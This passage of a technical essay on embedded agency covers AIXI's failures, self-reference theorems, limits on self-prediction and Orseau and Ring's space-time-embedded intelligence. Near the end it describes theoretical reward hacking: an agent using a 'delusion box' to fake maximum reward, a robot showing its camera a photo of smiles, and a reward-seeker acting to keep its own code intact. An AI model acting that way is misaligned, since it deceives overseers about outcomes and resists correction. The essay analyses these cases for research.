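In AIXI's theory, an environment receives only the agent's actions. Suppose two robots send the same action in the first round of a game. One found it with an efficient method and stayed cool, while the other searched for hours and overheated. The game gives the first robot a reward of 10 and the second a reward of 0. A deterministic environment cannot do this, because it is a function from actions to rewards and must give the same output for the same input. Making the environment random would not help, because both robots would then have the same chance of each reward. *Embedded Agency* argues more generally that an embedded agent has to optimise an environment that is not of type "function".

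We could give one particular robot the right rewards by writing an environment that simulates its computer and calculates the computer's temperature. The same environment would give the wrong rewards to a robot that used a more efficient method. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence requires environments that can score every agent, so it can't include this game.

An approximation of AIXI that thinks hard before every action would do badly here. It would overheat even when it chose P, and after a few rounds it would conclude that neither action wins a prize. It could win one by thinking less, but thinking less is not one of its actions. A chess clock raises the same problem. A player who finds a move in ten seconds is better off than one who takes an hour to find the same move.

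### Which actions are the agent's own

To score an agent in the Heating Up game, we must find it in the world and ask what it could have done. Soares points out that this is hard when the agent and the world are both deterministic. With AIXI, we can run an environment program on any series of actions because the program takes actions as input. A world that computes the agent takes no such input. It computes only the action the agent in fact takes, so we have to say what it would mean for the part of the world that computes the agent to output something else.

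An agent also has to decide which events in the world its decision controls. Caspar Oesterheld shows in *Naturalized induction* that this is a problem for both main theories of rational choice. Evidential decision theory recommends the action the agent would be most pleased to learn it had taken, so it counts everything the action is evidence for, while causal decision theory counts only what the action causes. Both theories need probabilities for the possible worlds, and an agent that updates those probabilities on its observations has to know which worlds contain it.

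In Oesterheld's first example, five worlds are equally likely. Two contain no agents, and a third contains none that has made your observation, so you are in the fourth or the fifth, each with probability one half. If the agent with your observation takes action 1 in the fourth world and action 2 in the fifth, your choice is conclusive evidence about which world you are in. An evidential agent therefore takes action 1 if the fourth world is better than the fifth.

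This is easy only because we assumed that we could recognise the agents. Two further problems show what happens when we can't:

- **One Button Per Agent.** Two similar agents with the same goals sit in separate rooms, each with a button. The first agent's button adds 1 unit of value to the world, and the second agent's button removes 50. You know that the first agent is you. Does the second one also count as you?
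- **One Button Per World.** There are two possible worlds, each with one such agent and one button. The button adds 1 unit in the first world and removes 50 in the second. You know that the agent in the first world is you. Does the agent in the second world count as you?

| | The other agent counts as you | It doesn't count as you |
|---|---|---|
| One Button Per Agent, causal | don't press | press |
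| One Button Per Agent, evidential | don't press | don't press |
| One Button Per World, both theories | don't press | press |

In the first problem, a causal agent that thinks it is equally likely to be either agent expects pressing to add (1 − 50)/2, or −24.5 units. If it is certain that it is the first agent, it expects to gain 1 unit. An evidential agent refuses to press in both cases if the two agents' choices are closely correlated, because its own press is evidence that the other agent will press too. In the second problem, an agent that doesn't count the other agent as itself concludes from its own existence that the second world isn't real, and presses the button. Here even an evidential agent's choice depends on whom it counts as itself.

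Oesterheld doubts that there is an objective answer, because we have no test for whether a physical process carries out a given algorithm. Comparing outputs is not enough, since merge sort and insertion sort put any list into the same order through very different steps. He describes an evidential agent that avoids the problem by pretending to be a non-physical copy of itself that exists alongside every possible world. The agent then considers only how its choice correlates with events in each world. It never presses the button in One Button Per World, even if the second world obviously contains nothing like it. The method also fails for causal decision theory, since a non-physical copy causes nothing.

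### Three questions for naturalised induction

These difficulties belong to the general problem of naturalised induction, which is how an agent should learn about a universe that contains and computes it. Soares compares it with the problem that Solomonoff solved. There, a predictor A gets a score S on each environment M, and its total score is

$$\mathrm{SI}(A)=\sum_{M}2^{-\mathrm{length}(M)}\,S_M(A)$$

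To write this down, we need a set of environments, with a score and a weight for each. Solomonoff's setting provides all three, but for an agent inside its world, it is an open question what each should be.

| Question | Predictor outside the world | Agent inside the world |
|---|---|---|
| Which environments? | all programs that print bits | those that embed the agent's algorithm |
| What score? | the logarithm of the probability it gave to each actual bit, added up | unknown |
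| What weights? | 2^−length | some preference for simple realities |

It is hard to specify the set of programs that could describe an agent's world, because most programs contain nothing like the agent and there is no accepted definition of what it means for a program to embed one. The set must also include the real world, even if present-day physics is wrong. Limiting the set to small, fast programs makes this harder, because a bounded predictor then excludes the world it runs in.

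The second question arises because an agent can change what it has to predict. A robot could put a bag over its camera and correctly predict darkness from then on, which would give it an excellent score under Solomonoff's rule. It is also unclear whether the robot should gain or lose marks for building a new sensor. Scoring by rewards has a similar problem. A robot rewarded when its camera shows smiling faces can hold a photograph of some in front of the lens. Soares concludes that we have to score what happens in the world, which brings back the problem of defining a goal in terms of fundamental physics.

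The third question depends on the first, because we can't weight possible realities by simplicity until we know what kind of thing they are. Soares notes that Orseau and Ring's theory of embedded agents leaves the third question open, since its users must supply the distribution over possible realities themselves.

### Proving and repairing the failures

Soares and Bensinger both conclude that AIXI is the wrong foundation for an agent in the world, but Cole Wyeth disagrees. His main argument in the series *AIXI Agent foundations* is that researchers should state AIXI's supposed failures rigorously in AIXI's own mathematics, and that many of them can be repaired there or will never arise in practice. He looked for a solid proof that AIXI can't work as an embedded agent and found none, which led to Wyeth and Hutter's paper on embeddedness failures. The paper proves a few results, some favourable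 to AIXI, about a version that predicts its own actions along with its percepts.

In *Open Problems in AIXI Agent Foundations* (2024), Wyeth writes that nobody has convincingly argued that an approximation of AIXI would have the anvil problem. He also proposes a small change to what AIXI takes its own past actions to have been, which seems to solve the problem in practice.

Suppose the robot chooses "left" a hundred times, but ten of those times engineers hold a magnet to its computer and the arm goes right. If the agent's record contains the altered actions, it shows ninety lefts followed by leftward movements and ten rights followed by rightward movements. Every movement matches the recorded action, so the agent has no reason to learn what the magnet did. Wyeth's agent instead recalculates what it would have chosen at each step and treats the results as its actions. Its record now shows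 a hundred lefts, ten of them followed by rightward movements, all with the magnet present. The simplest explanation is a law about how magnets affect that computer. An agent that has learned several such laws can infer that an anvil would permanently damage the computer.

Wyeth proves that if a program can describe the interference, this agent earns as much reward on average as AIXI would if the interference were simply part of its environment. Bensinger's Xia proposes much the same training, with a magnet on a fuse, but without the change to the record that lets the agent learn from it. The engineers still have to tamper harmlessly with the computer before the robot meets an anvil. The agent also still assumes that its choices are always right and that any departure from them comes from outside. This assumption suits damage better than upgrades. An approximation of the agent that was given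 a faster chip might come to treat its earlier, poorer choices as interference and so learn to value computing power, but Wyeth has not proved that it would.

His demand for proof is fair for the anvil, where both sides rely on guesses about which programs are shortest. But in the Heating Up game, the argument against AIXI is already a proof, and it holds whatever weights the programs have. A repair has to change what the environment receives as input. We could, for example, treat each stretch of thinking as an action, so that the agent can learn which thoughts overheat it. But some process must still choose the thoughts, and the heat from that process remains outside the model.

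## How much of its world an agent inside it can know

An agent in the Heating Up game would do better if it could predict how hot each line of thought would make it, but to do that it has to model its own computer as well as the box. Demski and Garrabrant argue in *Embedded Agency* that "An agent can't fit inside its own head", because a fully detailed model of the world would have to include an equally detailed model of the agent.

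Arguments about how much an agent can know of the world it is in tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the agent cannot store its whole world, and a counting argument proves a version of this. The second is that it cannot compute the world as fast as the world runs, which holds for agents that predict by simulating everything. The third, that it cannot contain a full description of itself, is false in its simplest form.

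### Storing the world

Suppose the agent has m bits of memory and the whole world, including the agent, has n bits. The agent has 2^m possible states and the world has 2^n. If n is larger than m, at least two states of the world must correspond to the same state of the agent, so the agent can't tell them apart. On average, each state of the agent corresponds to 2^(n − m) states of the world, which is eight for a 10-bit agent in a 13-bit world.

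The proof assumes that all 2^n states are possible. If the laws of physics allow far fewer, the agent might have enough memory to give each one a name. The proof also does not cover storing a program that generates the world. Such a program can be much smaller than the world, and the 160,000 bits Hutter gives for all known physics would fit on a cheap memory chip. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics and initial conditions but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.

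### Keeping up with the world

Soares's predictor considers only programs that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor itself needs more than t steps, so it gives probability zero to any world that contains it. For example, if the programs must also be shorter than 21 bits, there are about two million of them, and running them all could take two million times t steps. Raising t doesn't help, because the predictor's own running time grows with it.

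This assumes that the predictor tests a hypothesis by running it in full, but some predictions have shortcuts. To find where the hour hand of a clock will be in a million hours, we can divide a million by twelve and move the hand forward by the remainder, four hours, without simulating the hours in between. But a world that contains general-purpose computers can also contain computations that have no shortcut, and the agent's own reasoning may be one of them. Soares concludes that an embedded agent must be able to reason about worlds that it cannot compute.

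### Containing a description of oneself

The simple argument against self-description is that a full description of the agent, stored inside the agent, would have to include a description of that description, and so on forever. The following instruction shows how to avoid the regress:

Print the following twice, the second time in quotes: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotes:"

Anyone who follows the instruction prints all of it, including the quoted part. The quoted text doesn't need to contain a copy of itself, because it is used once as an order and once as text to copy. A program that prints its own source code in this way is called a quine.

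Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) states it as follows. Let f be any computable procedure that turns programs into programs. Then there is a program e such that

$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

Here φ_e is the function that program e computes, and the sign ≃ means that the two programs behave identically on every input. The proof constructs e in three steps:

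1. For any program x, let d(x) be the program "run x on its own code, treat the result as a program, and run that on the input".
2. Let v be a program that takes x and outputs f(d(x)).
3. Let e be d(v). When we run e, it runs v on v, which gives f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this is f(e), and e then runs it.

Letting f(x) be a program that prints x gives a quine, and replacing printing with another task gives a program that carries out that task on its own source code. An agent can therefore have its complete code available, and even reason about a world that contains this code.

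An agent can have its own code without knowing what the code will do. If it tries to find out by running a copy of itself, the copy will start by running another copy, and none of them will ever finish. The code is also fixed, while the contents of the agent's memory keep changing.

*What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (Wolpert, 2024) uses Kleene's theorem to prove that a universe can simulate itself if it has deterministic, computable laws and contains a general-purpose computer with extendable memory. In the proof, everything outside the computer has a finite number of possible states. The computer can calculate the complete state of the universe, including its own state, for any chosen moment. It can finish only after that moment, once its memory has grown, because the record must include everything that was in its memory at the time plus the state of the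 world outside.

### What an observer cannot distinguish

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer inside its world therefore can't always know that world's exact present state. The result covers classical and quantum systems, whether they evolve deterministically or by chance.

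*Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) summarises why an observer can't distinguish every state of a system that contains it. The observer's information about the whole system must be present in the observer's own state. If two states of the whole leave the observer in the same state, the observer can't tell them apart, and any non-trivial system has at least one such pair. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole. Counting bits would not establish this, because classical positions vary continuously, so both the observer and the whole have infinitely many states.

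A thermometer in a room is a simple example, since many arrangements of the air molecules produce the same reading. A larger instrument could tell some of those arrangements apart, but it would also be in the room and would add more states to distinguish.

The theorem would not apply if every difference in the outside world left its own trace in the observer. It does not show that any particular fact about the outside world is unknowable, and it does not restrict an observer outside the system. Breuer does use it to show that observers cannot measure the quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. In *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, Aerts (2018) reaches the related conclusion that no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

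### Devices that predict one another

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) treats prediction, observation and memory as the same kind of process. Let U be the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An inference device is a pair of functions on U. The setup X(u) describes how the device is configured in history u, and the conclusion Y(u) is its answer, yes or no. For example, the device could be a computer with a lamp that lights up for yes.

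Let Γ be some feature of the history with at least two possible values, such as tomorrow's weather. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a setup x that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?":

$$X(u)=x \;\Rightarrow\; \big(Y(u)=\text{yes exactly when } \Gamma(u)=\gamma\big)$$

No device can infer its own conclusion. If we ask the computer whether its lamp will stay dark, the answer "yes" lights the lamp and the answer "no" leaves it dark, so both are wrong. We can rephrase this as a question about the distant future. In a deterministic universe, we can take every state in which the lamp is lit, use the laws of physics to evolve those states forward by a century, and ask whether the universe will then be outside the resulting set. This is still the question about the lamp, so the computer can't be guaranteed to answer it correctly, even if someone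 has programmed the right answer into it.

Wolpert also proves that two devices cannot infer each other if they are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If they could, we could set up the first device to answer "Is the other lamp lit?", so that its lamp always matched the second one's. We could also set up the second to answer "Is the other lamp dark?", so that its lamp always differed from the first one's. Since the devices are independent, some possible history contains both setups, and in it the lamps would have to match and differ at once.

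In a stronger kind of inference, one device can force another into any setup and still infer its conclusion. No two devices can do this to each other, whether or not they are independent.

These proofs need no assumptions about chaos, quantum mechanics or the limits of computation, so they would apply even to a machine more powerful than any Turing machine. Wolpert concludes that Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong, "in a limited sense", to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error. But for every feature of the world, some possible device can infer it. A bystander, for example, can easily infer whether the computer's lamp is lit. The definition also requires a device to be right in every possible history, so the result on pairs doesn't tell us how often two good predictors must be wrong about each other.

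The limit matters in practice when a prediction affects what it predicts. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of someone mapping a road that is still under construction, while the builders read each map and build the road differently, so no fixed map can be right. One solution is to randomise, as reflective oracles do for questions that have no consistent fixed answer.

### A world that simulates the agent

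These results limit what an agent can know at one time. The big world hypothesis, which Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton put forward in 2024, concerns how an agent should deal with such limits. It holds that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent should keep adapting instead of settling on one fixed solution. Researchers usually test this by limiting the agent's memory or computing power. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent is part of its environment.

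The environment is a grid of cells that can simulate any algorithm. Every cell changes by the same rule, which depends only on a finite neighbourhood. In the Game of Life, for example, each cell has eight neighbours. An agent is an automaton built from some of these cells. It has input cells, output cells and a finite number of internal cells, with one rule for producing outputs and another for updating the internal state.

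The usual picture of an agent and a separate, partly visible environment is mathematically correct if everything that can affect the agent's internal cells passes through its input cells. Under that condition, an anvil that crushed the agent would have to count as an input.

An agent with m internal cells of one bit each has at most 2^m internal states, which limits its capacity. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 2^m steps and then repeat the same cycle of states. The grid may also need several steps to simulate one step of the agent, so the agent can run more slowly than its world.

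Lewandowski and colleagues measure an agent's ability to adapt by its interactivity. Behaviour here means the sequence of the agent's inputs and outputs, and K is Kolmogorov complexity. The interactivity over the next T steps is

$$\mathbb{I}_T = K(\text{future behaviour}) - K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

This is the number of bits that knowing the past saves in describing the future. The table gives approximate values for three agents that produce one bit per step, with T = 1,000.

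| Behaviour | Bits without the past | Bits given the past | Interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | few | few | near 0 |
| copies fresh random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | near 0 |
| repeats a stored random pattern of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | few | near 1,000 |

The agent in the last row scores highly although it only plays a recording, so high interactivity does not guarantee that an agent learns anything new. Lewandowski and colleagues call the link between interactivity and adaptability a speculative thesis.

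Their main theorem states that the greatest interactivity an agent can achieve grows with its capacity C:

$$\alpha C-O(1) \;<\; \max \mathbb{I}_T \;\le\; C+O(1)$$

Here α is a fraction below 1. The proof of the lower bound is based on an agent that uses part of its capacity to store its history and the rest to search for behaviour that is complex but predictable from that history. The upper bound relies on the claim that an agent can't generate behaviour more complex than its capacity allows.

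That claim seems doubtful when the inputs come from outside. Suppose a tiny agent watches a screen that repeats a random pattern of a million bits. Describing the agent's future inputs takes about a million bits without its past inputs and very few with them, so its interactivity is about a million bits, however little it can remember. The bound is more likely to hold for an agent that observes only its own actions.

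Their experiments use such an agent. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, and a linear predictor learns to predict future actions. At every step, a neural network called the policy plans ten actions ahead. The score is the prediction error of a frozen copy of the predictor minus the error of a copy that keeps learning. The policy is trained to raise this score, which rewards actions that are hard to predict now but easy to learn.

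Policies with only linear layers kept their score up, and their actions resembled a slowly changing wave. Policies with ReLU layers, which set negative values to zero, collapsed and produced no predictable pattern. Widening the linear networks helped slightly, and deepening them helped a lot. The networks had at most four layers, but training through ten planned actions made them behave like 40-layer networks. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability may partly explain why the ReLU networks failed.

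A second theorem states that an agent seeking interactivity does worse if it stops learning. This is partly true by definition for the score used in the experiments, because a predictor that has stopped learning makes the same errors as its frozen copy, which gives a score of zero. The experiments contain no outside world, so they test whether a network can keep changing its behaviour, not whether continual learning helps an agent cope with a world bigger than itself.

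### Coarse models and unfinished computations

An agent that can't model every particle can use a coarse model, which treats many states of the world as one. Its model may contain tables and chairs, or the temperature of a room instead of the motion of each molecule. Such a model is strictly false, but a Bayesian agent can still use it well. Demski and Garrabrant point out that if we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, an agent that starts by giving a model probability p does worse than that model by at most log₂(1/p) bits in total. For a model that starts at 1/1,000, the limit is about 10 bits.

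This holds even if every model is false, but in that case the agent's beliefs may switch between models forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be badly wrong. The guarantee covers predictions but not actions. An agent with several coarse models must also decide when to switch to a more detailed one and how to translate between them, and ordinary probability theory is little help with either.

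The agent can also assign probabilities to the results of computations it has not finished, which is called reasoning under logical uncertainty. Suppose a program will print 0 or 1 after running for a year, and the agent needs a forecast today. If nine in ten similar programs have printed 1, it might give 1 a probability of 0.9. It could treat a program that describes its own world the same way, and would no longer have to give that world probability zero just because it can't run the program to the end.

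Standard probability theory requires an agent to know every logical consequence of its beliefs. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory. If the agent starts with an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new theorem it proves, its beliefs can swing wildly without settling. The agent also can't tell how much an observation supports a hypothesis until it has worked out what the hypothesis predicts.

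Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, relaxes the usual standard of rationality, under which an agent's probabilities should protect it from any set of bets that is certain to lose money. Someone who has proved more theorems than a bounded agent can always find such bets against it, so logical induction requires protection only from bets that a fast computation could find.

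A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated version of part of *Embedded Agency*, objected that this method has the same flaw as Solomonoff's theory. It achieves its guarantee by running more slowly than the strategies it competes with, so an agent limited to those strategies can't use it. Another commenter replied that searching every possible chess game is also impractical, yet programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating the value of the resulting positions. The first answered that there are many ways to cut an ideal method short, and the ideal doesn't explain why some work much better than others. In chess, much depends on how well the program estimates a position's value, and a full search gives no guidance on that because it uses no estimates.

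## Space-time-embedded intelligence, in which the world computes the agent

We can avoid this problem by comparing programs directly instead of starting from an ideal method. A chess program with good shortcuts then ranks above one that runs out of time. The task is to find the program that would bring about the best results if we ran it, among all those that fit on a given machine. Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), set this task for a machine that is part of the world, so that other events can rewrite its memory, slow it down or destroy it. They build their definition in five stages, starting with two older theories in which the agent is outside the world.

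### Legg's measure and bounded optimality

The measure of intelligence that Shane Legg developed with Hutter scores a policy π, or rule for choosing actions, by the reward it can expect across all computable environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,V_\nu^{\pi}$$

Here K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for the environment ν, and V is the policy's expected total reward there, which must not exceed 1. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 1 bit and 3 bits. A policy with expected rewards of 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second would score 0.4/2 + 1/8, or 0.325. A policy with expected rewards of 0.6 and 0 would score lower, at 0.3.

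AIXI scores highest, but only because the measure ignores computing time. Orseau and Ring point out that an actual agent designed to this standard would compute forever and never act.

In 1995 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, working with Devika Subramanian, had already proposed a standard that takes time into account. Bounded optimality starts from a particular machine M. At each step, the machine runs the agent's program for a fixed time, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has not produced an action by then, the machine sends a default action and lets the program carry on at the next step. The best program is

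$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi\in\Pi^M}\sum_{q}p(q)\,u\big(h(\pi,q)\big)$$

Π^M is the set of programs that can run on the machine, and p(q) is the probability of environment q. The history h(π, q) lists the actions and observations that the program and the environment exchange, and u is the utility of that history.

This works for a chess clock, because a slow thinker makes default moves, but not for the Heating Up game, because the environment still receives only the agent's actions and not its heat.

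### Code and memory that can change

Orseau and Ring combine the two theories in their third stage. The agent has a fixed number of computing steps per turn and a memory of l̃ bits, which holds its code as well as its data. At each turn, the program π_t produces an action a_t and the program π_{t+1} that will run next. The new program is often the old one with the latest observation written into it, which is how the agent remembers, but it can also be completely different. If h_{<t} is the history before turn t, the value of the current program is

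$$V(\pi_t,h_{<t})=\sum_{a_t,\,\pi_{t+1}}\pi_t(a_t,\pi_{t+1}\mid o_{t-1})\sum_{o_t}\rho(o_t\mid h_{<t}\,a_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},h_{1:t})\big]$$

The first sum averages over the outputs the program might produce, since it may use random numbers. The second averages over the observations that might follow, with probabilities given by ρ. The square bracket adds this turn's utility, weighted by γ_t, to the value of the next program, which covers all later turns. No algorithm can work out which initial program has the highest value, but that program is an ordinary one that a real machine could run.

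Up to this point only the agent can change its code. In the fourth stage the agent is space-embedded, meaning that its code and memory are in the world. The program now only proposes its successor, π′, and the environment determines what the memory will actually contain:

$$V(\pi_t,h_{<t})=\sum_{\pi'_t}\pi_t(\pi'_t)\sum_{\pi_{t+1}}\rho(\pi_{t+1}\mid h_{<t}\,\pi_t\,\pi'_t)\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(h_{1:t})+V(\pi_{t+1},h_{1:t})\big]$$

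The history now consists of these programs and proposals. The memory usually contains what the agent proposed, but a magnet or an engineer can alter its contents. The formula no longer has separate actions and observations. Both are parts of the memory's contents, since the environment can read an action from the agent's memory and write an observation into it.

A space-embedded agent can predict that people will give it new sensors or better code. Orseau and Ring note that AIXI, its time-limited version and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine cannot predict this. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement.

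An environment that can read the agent's code can also discriminate against it. For any agent, there is an environment that always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. So no reward-seeking agent is asymptotically (in the long run) as good as every other agent in all environments. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) notes that in the standard theory, by contrast, a reward-seeking agent with a suitable exploration strategy can eventually learn every environment.

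The result depends on the agent's code, not its behaviour, so an agent could escape this particular environment by adding a line that does nothing. The result also doesn't prevent one agent from being the best on average. An environment that picks out one program must contain a description of that program. If the program has a million bits and no shorter description, a universal prior gives the environment a weight of about 2^−1,000,000.

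### The final equation

A space-embedded agent still has an unrealistic advantage, because an infinitely fast computer outside the world runs its code. The last stage removes this computer. In place of π_t(π′_t), the probability that the program's code gives to a proposal, Orseau and Ring put the probability that the world, in running the code, will arrive at that proposal. The world then does both halves of each turn, so they merge the halves into one:

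$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- **π₁** is the initial content of the agent's memory, both code and data, which the programmers choose.
- **π_t** is the content of that memory at step t. Π is the set of all possible contents, π_{<t} is the series of contents before step t, and π_{1:t} is the series that includes step t.
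- **ρ(π_t | π_{<t})** is the probability that the memory will contain π_t next, given its earlier contents. It covers the agent's own computation and everything else that can affect the memory.
- **u(π_{1:t})** is the utility of the series up to step t, a number from 0 to 1.
- **γ_t** is the weight of step t. The weights have a finite sum, so the total value is finite too.
- **l̃** is the greatest length, in bits, that the initial program may have, and Π^l̃ is the set of programs within that limit.
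- **π\*** is the initial program with the highest value.

| Stage | What runs the agent's code | Limits on the agent | What can change the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg's measure | an unlimited computer outside the world | none | nothing |
| Bounded optimality | a given machine outside the world | the machine's speed and memory | the agent, on Orseau and Ring's reading |
| Self-modifying agent | a given machine outside the world | fixed time per turn, l̃ bits | the agent |
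| Space-embedded agent | an unlimited computer outside the world | none | the agent and the environment |
| Space-time-embedded agent | the world | l̃ bits at the start, then whatever the world allows | the world, including the agent |

The final definition needs no time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets done, but it does need a limit on the length of the first program. A longer program can contain more ready-made answers to situations that might arise, so without a limit the best program might be infinitely long. With a limit of l̃ bits, the programmers choose from a finite set, and at least one program in it must be as good as any other. Later contents of the agent's memory need no such limit because nobody chooses them freely. If the agent finds a larger memory and fills it, ρ gives the probability of that event.

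AIXI's formula has a "max" at every future step, whereas Orseau and Ring's has a single "arg max", before the agent starts. If an anvil then crushes the computer, this is one more change in the memory's contents, and the formula does not assume that the agent will go on choosing well. The definition also covers the Heating Up game, because running the code now has physical effects. If two initial programs choose the same action but one overheats the machine, they get different values.

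### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring describe such a world in two ways. In the first, the world is a Turing machine with several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The machine uses this tape like any other working memory, and no separate device runs the agent. Adding more tapes gives a world with several agents.

The second example is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life. The initial program is a square of cells, and the cells around it can start in any state. Some pattern inside the square is the agent's "heart", and the utility is 1 while the pattern survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. A good initial program has to detect, avoid or block them.

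Suppose an initial program keeps the heart alive at each step with probability 0.9, and the t-th step after the start has weight 2^−t. If the heart survives the first step, that step contributes 1/2, and the situation is then the same as at the start except that the remaining weights are halved. The value V therefore satisfies V = 0.9 × (1/2 + V/2), which gives about 0.82. For a program with a survival probability of 0.8, the same calculation gives about 0.67.

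| Initial program | Value | Average number of steps survived |
|---|---|---|
| survives each step with probability 0.9 | 0.82 | 9 |
| survives each step with probability 0.8 | 0.67 | 4 |
| survives three steps for certain, then dies | 0.875 | 3 |

The last program has the highest value, although its heart stops soonest on average. Orseau and Ring describe the best program as the one that keeps the heart alive for the most steps on average, but when the weights fall this fast, a different program can have the highest value.

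In the same setting, learning can raise an agent's value even though the formula has no term for it. Suppose a glider arrives at every step, and ρ gives equal probability to a world where they all come from the left and one where they all come from the right. A program that always shields its left side survives forever in the first world and dies at once in the second, so its value is 0.5. Another program uses the first step to find out where the gliders come from, at a 10% risk of dying, and then shields the correct side. Its value is 0.9. If this second program takes 5,000 bits and the limit is 4,000, the programmers may have to settle for the one that always shields its left side.

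Neither program has to contain a description of the heart or the weights. The people who compare programs supply the utility function, and a program may protect the heart without representing it.

### Whether an agent can trust its memory

The program that learns where the gliders come from must store the answer, and the world can alter what it has stored. Orseau and Ring approached this problem in three companion papers, each giving the world a different kind of access to an agent modelled on AIXI.

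In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (2011), the environment can read the agent's code but not change it, while the agent can rewrite itself. The paper's Simpleton Gambit, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, offers an agent an enormous reward if it makes itself unable to choose further actions. An agent that maximises utility accepts. If it was wrong about the offer, it gets very little and can't correct the mistake. It therefore needs good evidence before it accepts, and that evidence is in its memory.

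In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau consider an agent with a "delusion box", which can replace incoming observations with any others the agent chooses. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to show the maximum reward once it is confident enough that the box exists. If it would otherwise earn an average of 0.5 per step, a probability of two-thirds is enough. After that, it can gain only by using the box for longer. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case where the environment can also rewrite the agent's code, the reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to keep that code intact.

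They also describe a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself.

The 2012 paper on memory covers forgery by an environment that can replace the agent's whole record of past actions and observations but cannot change its code. The agent can test the record by working out what it would have done at each step. If the record contains an action that the agent's policy would not have chosen, the record has been altered.

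The environment can defeat this test with a simple trick. It lets the agent run for ten steps, deletes the last five entries, alters the last remaining observation and starts again. The altered observation came after all the actions still in the record, so those actions match the agent's policy and the agent never notices that it has lost half of its experience.

A trustworthy watch would reveal the missing entries, because the record must have one entry for each step. Orseau and Ring argue that an environment could still fool a reward-seeking agent any number of times. In some environments such an agent eventually stops exploring, and an ordinary program can then predict its actions and produce a complete false history in which the agent does exactly what it would have done. The same applies to an agent that seeks only to predict correctly. A knowledge-seeking agent is harder to deceive.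 If its actions were always predictable, the environment could hide a difference in how it responds to actions the agent never takes, but this agent eventually finds all such differences. Orseau and Ring conclude that an environment can forge the agent's record only finitely often. Their argument is not a full proof, and they concede that some simple transformation of a genuine record might still fool the agent.

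All these tests assume that the agent's code has not changed. If the world can also rewrite the code, as in the final definition, the agent may be checking its record against the wrong policy. Orseau and Ring leave that case open.

Memory loss also gives an advantage to agents that act at random. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment resets its memory to the same state after each step. The environment records the action the agent takes at step 2, and afterwards gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent takes the other action. A deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same state, so it never receives a reward. An agent that chooses by tossing a coin receives an average of 1/2 per step. This proves that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, can be the best in every world of this kind.

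An agent that knows its memory may be false can still ask which worlds would have produced it. For an agent that only observes, Orseau and Ring give a memory state m the probability

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m)=\sum_{q}w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

The environment q has prior weight w_q, and q_t is the memory it produces at step t. The agent doesn't know what time it is, so the second sum adds up the weights of all the steps at which that memory is m. The sum of all the weights is Γ.

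Suppose the memory contains a string of twenty 1s. It could be a record of twenty observations, from a world that adds a 1 at each step. Or it could be a fixed pattern that was there from the start, in which case none of those observations took place. Say the first world's program is 5 bits long and the second's is 10, because it has to specify the number 20.

| World | Steps at which the memory is twenty 1s | Weight if γ_t = 2^−t | Weight if γ_t = 2^−K(t), with K(20) = 5 |
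|---|---|---|---|
| genuine record, 5 bits | step 20 only | 2^−25 | about 2^−10 |
| fixed pattern, 10 bits | every step | 2^−10 | about 2^−10 |

With the first set of weights, the agent should conclude at odds of about 33,000 to 1 that its past never happened. With the second, the odds are about even. How much the agent should trust its memory thus depends on how the designers weight time, and it cannot learn from experience which weighting is right.

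Actions make this harder. To choose well, the agent must predict what it will do at the next step, when it will again be unsure of its past. To infer that past, it must consider what it would have done in every earlier state it might have been in, and so on without end. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely, but suspect there may be "no perfect, canonical way" to assign these probabilities.

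### Who chooses, and where the agent ends

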